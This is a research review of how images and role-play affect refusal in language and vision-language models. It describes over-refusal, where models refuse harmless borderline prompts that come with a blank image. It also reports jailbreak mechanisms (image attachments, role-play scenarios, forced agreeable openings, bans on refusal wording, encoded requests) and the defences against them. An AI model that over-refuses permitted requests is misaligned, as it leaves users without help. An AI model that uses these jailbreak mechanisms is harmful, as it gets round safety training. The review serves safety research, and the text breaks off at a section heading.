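*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* shows that a refusal direction computed from typed requests can be useful for images, after a correction. This suggests that images can trigger the mechanism that refuses text, since the direction should otherwise be useless for them.

The researchers computed the direction from typed requests alone, as a difference of means. They then asked models to describe safe and unsafe pictures, and amplified whatever part of each hidden state lay along the direction:

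h′ = h + α(h · d)d,

where h is the hidden state, d is the refusal direction with length 1, and α sets the strength. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. But it also caused over-refusal, and at one layer of Gemma 3 4B it led to refusal of 96.4% of the safe pictures.

The cause was a component shared by images. Hidden states for both safe and unsafe pictures lay far along the refusal direction. To estimate this component, the researchers ran plain images in random colours through the model and averaged the hidden states. They then subtracted this average from each picture's hidden state, a step called centring.

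Suppose an unsafe picture has a projection of 6.4 on the refusal direction, a safe picture 5.8, and the coloured images 6.0 on average. Both pictures appear on the refusal side. After centring, the unsafe picture is at +0.4 and the safe one at −0.2, so the sign now separates them. The researchers' method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), strengthens the refusal direction only when the centred projection is positive.

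The table shows refusal rates in per cent before and after applying MARS.

| Model | Unsafe pictures | Safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 |

Without centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Eight coloured images were enough to correct most of this over-refusal. MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of visual reasoning from 50.8% to 38.2%. It is debatable whether a model should refuse to describe an unsafe picture at all, since a content moderator might need the description.

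*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Adding directions derived from harmful text made the models more likely to refuse harmful combinations of image and text that they had previously accepted, but it generally made them more likely to refuse harmless inputs too.

### How both findings can be true

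Refusal directions can transfer to images even if images have almost no safety neurons of their own. A direction combines thousands of numbers, so it can carry a signal that no single neuron contributes much to. The search for safety neurons tested candidates one at a time, so it would miss such a signal.

Disabling the text neurons reduced refusal of harmful pictures, which also suggests that text and pictures share part of the refusal mechanism. The simplest explanation is that both can trigger the same refusal, but pictures trigger it less reliably. MARS compensates by correcting the hidden state and strengthening the signal. Its success shows that the hidden state contains usable information about harm. The unmodified models evidently made little use of that information, since they refused less than a quarter of the unsafe pictures.

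Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, offer an explanation for the unreliability. They computed a refusal direction, r, by comparing typed harmful requests that a model had refused with those it had accepted. They then measured the average shift in the hidden state when the same request arrived partly or wholly as images or audio. They subtracted this shift's projection onto r and called what remained the drift direction, g. In all three models they tested, the further the hidden state had moved along g, the more refused and accepted harmful requests overlapped along r and the more often attacks succeeded.

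To test whether drift was a cause, Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of g from the hidden states. Because g is at right angles to the refusal direction r, this does not change the refusal signal at that layer. Yet the signal grew stronger in later layers, especially for harmful requests, and attack success fell. A version that adjusts the correction to each input reduced attack success for image requests from 82.1% to 17.1% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and from 83.8% to 48.5% on the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B. Strong uniform corrections damaged performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because the drift also contains information about the image.

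Some researchers have found much more overlap between neurons for text and images. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, selected neurons that were strongly active on unsafe inputs but not ordinary ones, and kept those common to text, images and audio. Disabling these shared neurons raised average attack success from 29.1% to 45.2% on a Qwen model, while disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.4%. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports an overlap of around 70% to 80% between safety neurons for text and images within each language.

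The different criteria may explain much of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues started from the top 3% of neurons in each layer and tested the shared set as a group, so the set could include many neurons too weak to pass an individual test. Their result supports a shared mechanism, while Li and colleagues' results suggest that no small group of neurons is dedicated to harmful pictures.

### What a blank image does to refusal

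Drift could come from what a picture shows or from the presence of any image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an image's presence by attaching the same blank white canvas to typed requests, so the canvas carried no information about any of them.

They tested ordinary requests, harmful requests, and borderline prompts, which are harmless but sound as if they might be harmful. The borderline prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Each entry in the table is based on 100 prompts and gives the percentage without an image, then with the canvas.

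| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline harmless prompts refused | Attack success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
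| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused five times as many borderline prompts when they came with a blank canvas, although it still answered nearly all the ordinary requests. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern. The canvas made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash but made Pixtral-12B much more likely to help with harmful requests.

The borderline prompts in this test covered only deception and harassment, because Zhang and colleagues had taken them from the start of a file sorted by topic. They repeated the test with 300 prompts on ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. The increases were slightly larger, at 52 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

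### What the controls rule out

An attached image changes several things about a request at once, so the researchers ran further tests to eliminate simpler explanations.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models react only to blank images | Attach a line drawing of a rabbit | Refusal of borderline prompts still rose, to 58% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44% on GPT-4o mini |
| The input is longer | Add as many tokens of irrelevant text as the canvas uses | On Qwen3-VL-8B, the text never raised refusal above its usual 54%, while the canvas raised it to as much as 86% |
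| The model reacts to a mention of an image | Include the same sentence about images with and without the canvas | On Qwen3-VL-8B, the canvas still raised refusal from 59% to 79% |
| The company's own filter refuses the request | Run open models without any filter | Refusal rose by 28 to 32 points on Qwen3-VL-8B in three separate runs |
| The judge model misreads the answers | Score the same answers with a judge from another company | The three affected commercial models still showed increases of 34 to 57 points |

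These controls show that the effect can occur without a filter, but filters could still contribute to it in the commercial models. Zhang and colleagues also ran one open model, Gemma 3 12B, on their own computers and through Amazon's commercial service, and got nearly identical results. This is weak evidence about large effects, because the canvas raised refusal on Gemma 3 12B by only 7 points. The effect is large in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the researchers chose to study it further for that reason, so it may not be typical of open models.

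Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ignore the image reduced its refusal of borderline prompts only from 64% to 52%, still far above the 10% without an image. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same instruction increased refusal from 14% to 47%. Further tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash used no image. It refused 14% of prompts with no added instruction, 24% with an instruction to respond to the text, and 40% when the instruction also described any attached file as a meaningless placeholder. Changing "file" to "image" made no significant difference. The model was apparently reacting to the suggestion that something was attached.

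The centring experiments suggest one way a blank image could increase refusal. In some models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, the hidden states of plain coloured images already lean towards refusal. This might be enough to make a model refuse a borderline request without affecting its response to an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so they could not test this.

### Could the extra caution be reasonable?

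People might attach images more often to risky requests than to safe ones. If so, a model could reasonably treat an attachment as weak evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues leave this possibility open because they had no data on how real users behave.

They argue, however, that a sensible policy of this kind should not depend on which uninformative image the user attaches. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 points more often with a large canvas than with a small one. GPT-4o mini responded similarly to every image they tried. This is good evidence that some models apply the cue badly, but those models might still have learned it from a real pattern in their training data.

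The extra caution also prevented some harm, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If a proportion p of requests is harmful, the canvas pays for itself only when one harmful answer is at least k times as bad as one unnecessary refusal, where

k = ((1 − p) / p) × (increase in unnecessary refusals / reduction in harmful answers).

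For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was 51 points and the reduction was 18. If 1% of requests are harmful, k is 99 × 51/18, or about 280. This overstates k because it treats every harmless request as borderline, and the canvas hardly affected ordinary requests to this model.

### When a blank image weakens refusal

In earlier studies, LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern to Claude and GPT-4o mini. Wei and colleagues report that adding a blank image to openly harmful typed requests raised jailbreak success by 28.13%. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model and saw attack success rise from 37% to 76%. The blank image changed the outcome for 39 of the 100 requests, each time from not giving harmful help to giving it. Researchers disagree about whether a model still recognises the harm in such cases.

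Weak safety training may be part of the reason. MARS found that the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33% of harmful typed requests even without an image. Pixtral-12B also often gave harmful help before the canvas was added. But weak training cannot fully explain the differences between models, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B both refused nearly all harmful requests, and only Qwen3-VL-8B became more cautious with a canvas. New versions of a model usually change the image encoder, training data and safety training together, so Zhang and colleagues could not identify which change was responsible.

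The difference in attack success between a typed request alone and the same request with a harmful picture combines the effect of the picture's content with the effect of attaching any image. On Pixtral-12B, adding a blank canvas raised attack success by 33 points, an increase that a researcher making only this comparison could wrongly attribute to the picture's content.

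## When an image jailbreak works, did the model miss the harm?

LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses some harmful requests when the user types them alone, but answers the same requests when they come with an image. The image may lead the model to class the request as harmless, or the model may still class it as harmful but fail to refuse. The evidence for the first explanation comes mainly from requests whose harm is only in the image, and the evidence for the second mainly from requests that state the harm in typed text. Both explanations may therefore be right, each for a different kind of request.

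### Safety perception distortion

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue for the first explanation in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B two versions of each input, one with a typed request and an image, and the other with a written caption in place of the image. The two versions had similar content, so any difference in the models' hidden states should come mostly from the image itself.

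The researchers trained linear probes at each layer to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones, using the hidden state at the last token.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with captions | Requests with captions | 90% |
| Requests with images | Requests with images | 65% |
| Requests with captions | Requests with images | 60% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. In the last row, the probe classed about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Adding an image seemed to move the hidden state towards the region where safe text normally falls.

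To measure this movement, Zou and colleagues computed a safety direction, s, by subtracting the average hidden state of unsafe text from that of safe text. They also computed the average shift, m, from the caption versions to the image versions. The cosine similarity between m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that had succeeded as jailbreaks and below 0.2 for requests the model had refused. Even blank images moved the hidden state somewhat towards the safe side.

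Their correction, ShiftDC, assumes that a picture and its caption should look equally dangerous. For each new input, the model writes a caption, and m becomes the difference between the hidden states of the image version and the caption version. ShiftDC then removes the part of m that lies along s:

h′ = h_image − ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) s.

Suppose the caption version has hidden state (2, 1), the image version has (5, 3), and the safety direction s is (1, 0). The shift m is (3, 2), of which (3, 0) lies along s. Subtracting that part from the image version's hidden state gives (2, 3). The result matches the caption's position along s but keeps the rest of the shift, which may contain useful information about the picture.

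The main test used MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in 13 scenarios. With typed text alone, the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 49.2%.

| Image | Without ShiftDC | With ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture related to the request | 45.4 | 38.0 |
| Text drawn in an image | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| Picture and text together | 70.5 | 43.6 |

These averages combine scenarios with very different results. Zou and colleagues list eight of the 13 separately, and in those eight, average attack success with picture and text together fell from 53% to 10%. Given the overall averages, it must have fallen only from about 98% to 97% in the other five, where it was about 92% even with typed text. ShiftDC restores the refusals that a model would give to text, so it can do little where those refusals are missing. The researchers also identified refusals by keyword counting, which can inflate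 the measured attack success.

ShiftDC barely changed LLaVA's score on a test of ordinary visual questions, from 30.5 to 30.4. When the researchers asked models to classify inputs as safe or unsafe, ShiftDC raised their accuracy on image inputs to about the level for text. The rate at which they misclassified harmless inputs as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence for perception distortion, because the correction changed the models' safety classifications as well as whether they answered.

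### Recognise but fail to refuse

Wei and colleagues object to the data behind this account. When researchers put the harm in the picture, they also make the typed request milder, for example by replacing the name of an activity with "this activity". Because both the image and the wording change, either could explain a successful jailbreak.

To avoid this, Wei and colleagues left the harm in the typed text and added images to it. They report three observations from LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B:

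1. Harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed separate groups in the hidden states. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In LLaVA, the first direction separated harmless from harmful requests, and the second separated refused from answered ones.
2. Linear probes sorted inputs into these three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers.
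3. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, such as a reminder that the activity was illegal.

They conclude that the model recognises the harm but enters a state in which it does not refuse. On this account, the image pushes the hidden state from the refused group towards the answered group. The jailbreak direction runs between the averages of those two groups:

d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖.

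To find how far an image moves a particular request in this direction, they compare the hidden state with the image to the hidden state for the same text without it:

Δh = h_image+text − h_text, and j = Δh · d.

The number j is the jailbreak-related shift. Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes it from the last token's hidden state when it makes up a large enough part of the total movement:

h′ = h_image+text − j d, if j / ‖Δh‖ > 0.2.

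Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and an image moves a request's hidden state from (1, 1) to (6, 1). Then Δh is (5, 0) and j is 3. Dividing j by the length of Δh gives 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the defence subtracts 3d and leaves (4.2, −1.4). If an image moves a harmless request's hidden state by (4, −3), j is zero and the defence doesn't change it.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after applying JRS-Rem. Every input combined an openly harmful typed request with a related picture and an image containing harmful keywords.

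| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 | 49.8 → 21.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 39.2 → 9.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 | 43.6 → 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 4.3 | 13.8 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 7.0 → 3.1 |

On LLaVA, removing an equally large component in a random direction left attack success on HADES at 84.2%, and ShiftDC reduced it only to 72.9%. JRS-Rem had little effect on ordinary tasks, with LLaVA's score on visual questions falling from 32.1 to 31.6.

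Computing d takes only 50 answered and 50 refused requests, but the defence also requires access to the model's hidden states, so it cannot be used through a commercial service that returns only answers. It corrects only the movement that an image causes, so it does not address typed jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 19 billion parameters.

### Different data and different probes

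The two studies mostly tested different things, so their findings conflict less than the names suggest.

| | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm is stated | Mainly in the picture | In the typed text |
| Text version used for comparison | Same request with a caption | Same request with no image |
| What the probes separate | Safe from unsafe inputs | Harmless, refused harmful and answered harmful inputs |
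| What the probes learn from | Text in one test, images and text in another | Images and text |

When the typed request is openly harmful, a probe can succeed by using the text alone. The near-perfect probes therefore show that adding an image does not erase the harm stated in words, but they reveal little about whether the model would have recognised the same harm in a picture. *VLSBench* (2024) identifies a similar problem in safety tests, where models could learn to reject unsafe inputs from the typed queries alone.

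When only the picture contains the harm, poor probe accuracy could mean that the model missed a clear harm or that the picture was ambiguous. The caption doesn't fully control for this, because a vision-language model wrote each caption after receiving the request and might have stated a harm that the picture only suggested.

A probe trained on text can also fail on images even when the hidden states still contain the information it needs. If images move every hidden state in the same direction, the probe's boundary will be in the wrong place. The centring experiments with MARS found such a common shift, and correcting for it made a refusal direction from text useful on images. A shift like this could explain the 60% result in Zou and colleagues' study, but not the 65% result, because that probe was trained on images and training could have placed its boundary anywhere.

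Both studies also took hidden states at the last token, which makes it harder to tell whether the model recognised the harm. In text-only models, the hidden state at the end of the template tracks refusal more closely than harmfulness. The safety direction also mixes the two, as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction does. A shift towards "safe" at this position might therefore be a weaker refusal signal, while an earlier token still represents the harm. If so, Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues could be describing the same event in different words.

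### What the probes do not prove

A probe may separate two groups of requests by something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states that typed requests produced in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets.

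To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon, for example, became one about making bread. The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied heavily on how harmful requests are usually worded.

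This problem could affect Wei and colleagues' three-way probes. Their 3,000 harmless examples came from LLaVA's training data, while the harmful examples came from two safety benchmarks. The groups differed in style and source as well as harm, so an accurate probe might have learned to detect benchmark-style questions rather than harm.

The separation between refused and answered requests is less informative than it looks, because the researchers sorted those requests by the model's answer. The hidden state just before an answer should contain information about how that answer will begin, so the two groups would probably separate even if the model had mistaken every answered request for a harmless one. The difference between answered harmful requests and harmless requests matters more, although the two sets came from different sources, which weakens the comparison. Zou and colleagues also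 sorted requests by outcome when they compared successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, so their comparison shares the first weakness.

The jailbreak direction is better supported. Directions computed from three different datasets worked about equally well in the defence, and so did directions computed from single categories of harm, such as privacy or violence. Wei and colleagues also added the direction to the hidden states of requests that LLaVA had refused. This turned up to 80.1% of them into successful jailbreaks, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. The direction affects whether the model refuses, but these tests do not show what happens to the model's judgement of harm.

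Safety warnings would be more direct evidence that the model recognised the harm, but the keyword list used to identify them includes ordinary phrases such as "it is important to note" and "please note that", which could appear in cooking advice. A warning may also come after several sentences of harmful instructions, when the model could be reacting to its own answer. Such a warning would show that the model eventually recognised the harm, but not that it did so before deciding whether to refuse.

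The success of either defence cannot settle the argument, because moving a hidden state towards refusal should produce more refusals whether the model had missed the harm or recognised it. The reply-inversion test would be more useful because it separates judging harm from refusing. Zou and colleagues' classification test comes closest, and it supports perception distortion for their data. By contrast, *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary signs that refusal signals can weaken while the harmful meaning remains readable inside a model.

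For openly harmful text, the second explanation seems more likely, because the model can still read the words and the image mainly changes how it responds. But the evidence doesn't show that the model had classed every request it answered as harmful.

### Results from newer models

Both explanations may apply less well to newer models. Zou and colleagues analysed two 7-billion-parameter models, and Wei and colleagues' main analysis used models from the same period. On Qwen3-VL-8B, adding pictures and keyword images to openly harmful requests succeeded only 2.4% to 7.0% of the time, so there are few failures to explain.

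ShiftDC also transferred poorly. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested it on newer models and on harm in different parts of the input. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after the correction.

| Where the harm is | Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the combination | SIUO | 46.7 → 42.5 | 68.9 → 57.5 |
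| Only in the combination | HoliSafe | 56.7 → 86.5 | 82.2 → 80.5 |
| In the picture | VLSBench | 34.1 → 35.1 | 69.4 → 65.1 |
| In the picture | HoliSafe | 92.5 → 80.6 | 96.7 → 94.9 |
| In the text | HoliSafe | 33.3 → 42.2 | 52.2 → 55.3 |
| In both | HoliSafe | 27.1 → 36.8 | 41.3 → 48.2 |

ShiftDC's correction made both models less safe when the typed text was harmful. It also lowered Gemma's score on MME, a test of ordinary visual tasks, from 2,111 to 1,479. These results come from researchers promoting a rival method, but the losses in safety are large enough to cast doubt on ShiftDC as a general remedy.

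Adding an image does not make every model more likely to treat a request as safe. A blank canvas weakened refusal in LLaVA but made Qwen3-VL-8B more cautious, and its hidden states for plain coloured images already leaned towards refusal. A correction designed for LLaVA's shift might therefore remove the caution that an image adds in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### When neither part is harmful alone

Recognition most plausibly fails when a harmless sentence and a harmless picture become dangerous together. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user who feels extremely cold shares a picture of an open fire and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands. A model that simply picks the warmest place in the picture will recommend the fire, which would burn the user.

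This user has no harmful goal, so the model has missed a hazard rather than a harmful intent. Benchmarks for combined harm often include both kinds of case, and in both the model has to infer the danger from how the words and the picture relate.

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise harm in 8,187 pairs of real images and text. Human annotators rated the image, the text and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models then classified the pairs, which tests recognition without requiring a refusal. Accuracy was around 90% when the image, text and pair were all unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when a safe image and safe text made an unsafe pair.

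Some of these errors began with a mistake about the image or the text alone, but in 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both correctly when given them separately. Palaskar and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which models classed a safe or borderline pair as unsafe because one part looked alarming. A model that classifies a pair by whether either part looks alarming will make both mistakes.

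Models can also miss harm that comes from combining several pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) joined individually harmless images into sets, some of which were harmful as a whole. GPT-5.4 caught 58.5% of the harmful sets, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 64.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71.4%. Each model wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe sets. Four commercial moderation services caught only 10% to 30% of the harmful ones. The weakness therefore extends beyond small open models, although none of the three models named here is its developer's latest.

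*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but only 53.3% when it depended on the picture. The researchers read 200 of the model's unsafe answers, half from cases where the picture was harmful and half from cases where the text and picture were each harmless on their own. Of these answers, 37% ignored the dangerous element of the picture, and the other 63% addressed it but showed no sign of recognising the danger. In one answer, the model correctly identified an object as a firearm and then gave general advice on changing its parts.

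In these cases, the model often recognised the relevant object but seems to have missed what it meant for safety. They look different from the harmful answers with warnings that Wei and colleagues reported. However, the lack of a warning does not prove that the model failed to represent the danger internally.

The same researchers measured attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to later calculations. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while image tokens with harmful meanings received 3.0% of the attention paid to the image. They take this as evidence that the model gives too little weight to harmful content in images. These percentages are hard to compare because an image usually has far more tokens than a short question, so any one object is likely to receive a smaller share.

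The intervention provides better evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B already had some ability to recognise such dangers. A direction derived from harmful text was refined using 300 harmful and 217 harmless examples, then added to the model's hidden states. On SIUO, a benchmark of combined harm that was not used for the refinement, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. Stock refusals would not have counted as helpful, so the model must have used the request and the picture to give better advice. This suggests that the model can often work out the danger but normally doesn't, or doesn't use the result.

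Training can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues started with versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B that gave safe answers to 26.3% and 13.2% of the SIUO inputs. They trained both on 1,400 examples, half with a harmful combination and half with a harmless question about the same image. Safe answers rose to 69.5% and 73.7%, while refusal of harmless requests on a separate test rose from 0.2% to 7.0% and 6.3%. The models may have learned to check for dangers they could already recognise, since 1,400 examples are probably too few to teach them what fire is or that it burns.

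Lee and colleagues then used nine methods to find directions in the trained Qwen model's hidden states that separated harmful combinations from harmless inputs. They measured the separation by AUC, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Four methods scored 1.000, but removing the directions they found lowered the share of safe answers by only 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5 points. Removing the directions found by three other methods lowered it by 26 to 45 points, but also damaged the model so badly that many of its answers no longer made sense.

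The trained model's hidden states therefore contained information about whether a combination was harmful, but its refusals did not depend on the directions that showed this most clearly. The test used only 80 inputs, and even random directions had an average AUC of 0.678, so some of the separation may reflect easily detected differences between the groups. The model had also just learned to refuse harmful combinations, so the result does not show whether the original model recognised them.

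## Why do role-play and instruction attacks work on a model that recognises harm?

A role-play prompt adds a character, a scene and some rules for the answer, but usually states the harmful request openly. Experiments on text-only models suggest that the model often still recognises the harm and that the added text weakens the refusal. Some other disguises, such as writing the request as computer code, seem to hide the harm from the model as well as weaken the refusal.

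### Two causes proposed in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails in text-only models. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the first two goals. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered, so it answers instead of refusing.

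Researchers tested how competing objectives affect GPT-4's refusals, using 32 harmful requests. When instructed to begin its answer with an agreeable opening, the model gave harmful help on 7 requests, compared with 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. An instruction that banned the usual wording of refusals produced harmful help on 8, and reversing its rules reduced this to zero. The researchers' explanation is that the model follows an instruction that looks harmless, then continues as it began because a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening in ordinary text.

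The test of mismatched generalisation used encoded text, which turns the request into a string of letters and digits that looks like nonsense. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 34% of requests when both the request and the answer were encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack. The best role-play prompt succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%).

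Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt but gave harmful help on 38% of the encoded requests. It also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play prompts, so it may have learned in training to refuse the role-play framing itself.

Role-play and claimed instructions fit competing objectives, and encoded text fits mismatched generalisation. Persuasion is harder to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of an educational purpose as competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. But a persuasive prompt often rewrites the request too, which might take it outside what safety training covered.

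The conflict between playing a role and staying safe also appears without a jailbreak. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models portrayed villains less convincingly than good characters and had the most trouble with traits such as deceit and manipulation.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could only test closed models from the outside, so the two causes they proposed remained hypotheses about training. Later researchers looked inside open models to see whether each kind of prompt affects the model's recognition of harm, its refusal, or both.

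### What role-play changes before the answer

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied four text-only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both into the same role-play prompts. Role-play cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%, depending on the model and benchmark. The role-play rates are averages over four prompts.

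The researchers then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived in the hidden states:

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²,

where r is the average difference without role-play and δ is the average difference with it. Suppose r is (3, 4) and δ is (3, 1). Then ρ is 13/25, or 0.52, so about half of the original difference remains. They computed this at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens that introduce the answer.

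| Requests from AdvBench, later layers | ρ at the request | ρ at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play overturned the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

The harm signal stayed fairly strong at the request but mostly disappeared where the answer begins. This matches the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found at similar positions.

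However, part of the contrast follows from the order of the text. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so instructions placed after the request cannot weaken the signal at the request itself. The role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked a standard system message that the plain requests had, which could also explain some of the contrast. This is less likely because Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

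To find out which parts of a role-play prompt matter, the researchers separated the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions about the task and answer. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding closing instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by only another 12.4 points. So in these prompts, much of the apparent effect of playing a character came from the scenario and the closing instructions.

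They also tested whether the changed hidden states caused the compliance. They shifted the hidden states at the start of the answer towards their average for prompts without the scenario, but left the prompt unchanged. On requests not used to compute the shift, the shift cut harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The shift affects refusal, but it doesn't selectively restore the model's response to harm.

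In Llama-3.1-8B, three attention heads accounted for much of the scenario's effect. Replacing their outputs with those from the same prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads are probably not the whole mechanism.

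### Moving away from the assistant persona

Refusal may also depend on the model staying in character as an AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this on three text-only models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They took each model's average hidden state when answering normally and subtracted its average hidden state when playing many different roles. The resulting direction, v, measures how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

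Prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Moving the hidden states towards the assistant end made harmful answers less common. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

The researchers then prevented the hidden state from moving too far from the assistant persona:

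h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 2 and a hidden state has a projection of 1.2, the formula adds 0.8v. If the projection is already above 2, nothing changes. Applied at several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ordinary abilities.

An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance does not fully explain the harm. The choice of character may therefore matter more in these prompts than in Chowdhury and colleagues', which used roles such as analysts and relied mainly on the scene and instructions.

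*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also found that, in text-only models, role-play adds a persona signal distinct from refusal. Strengthening refusal alone left attack success at 38.0%, and suppressing the persona alone left it at 79.5%. Doing both reduced it to 17.5%. However, these models were not transformers, the design behind most language models. In the transformers tested, the persona direction was aligned with refusal instead of opposed to it, so the same correction might not work on them.

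### Three attacks with different internal patterns

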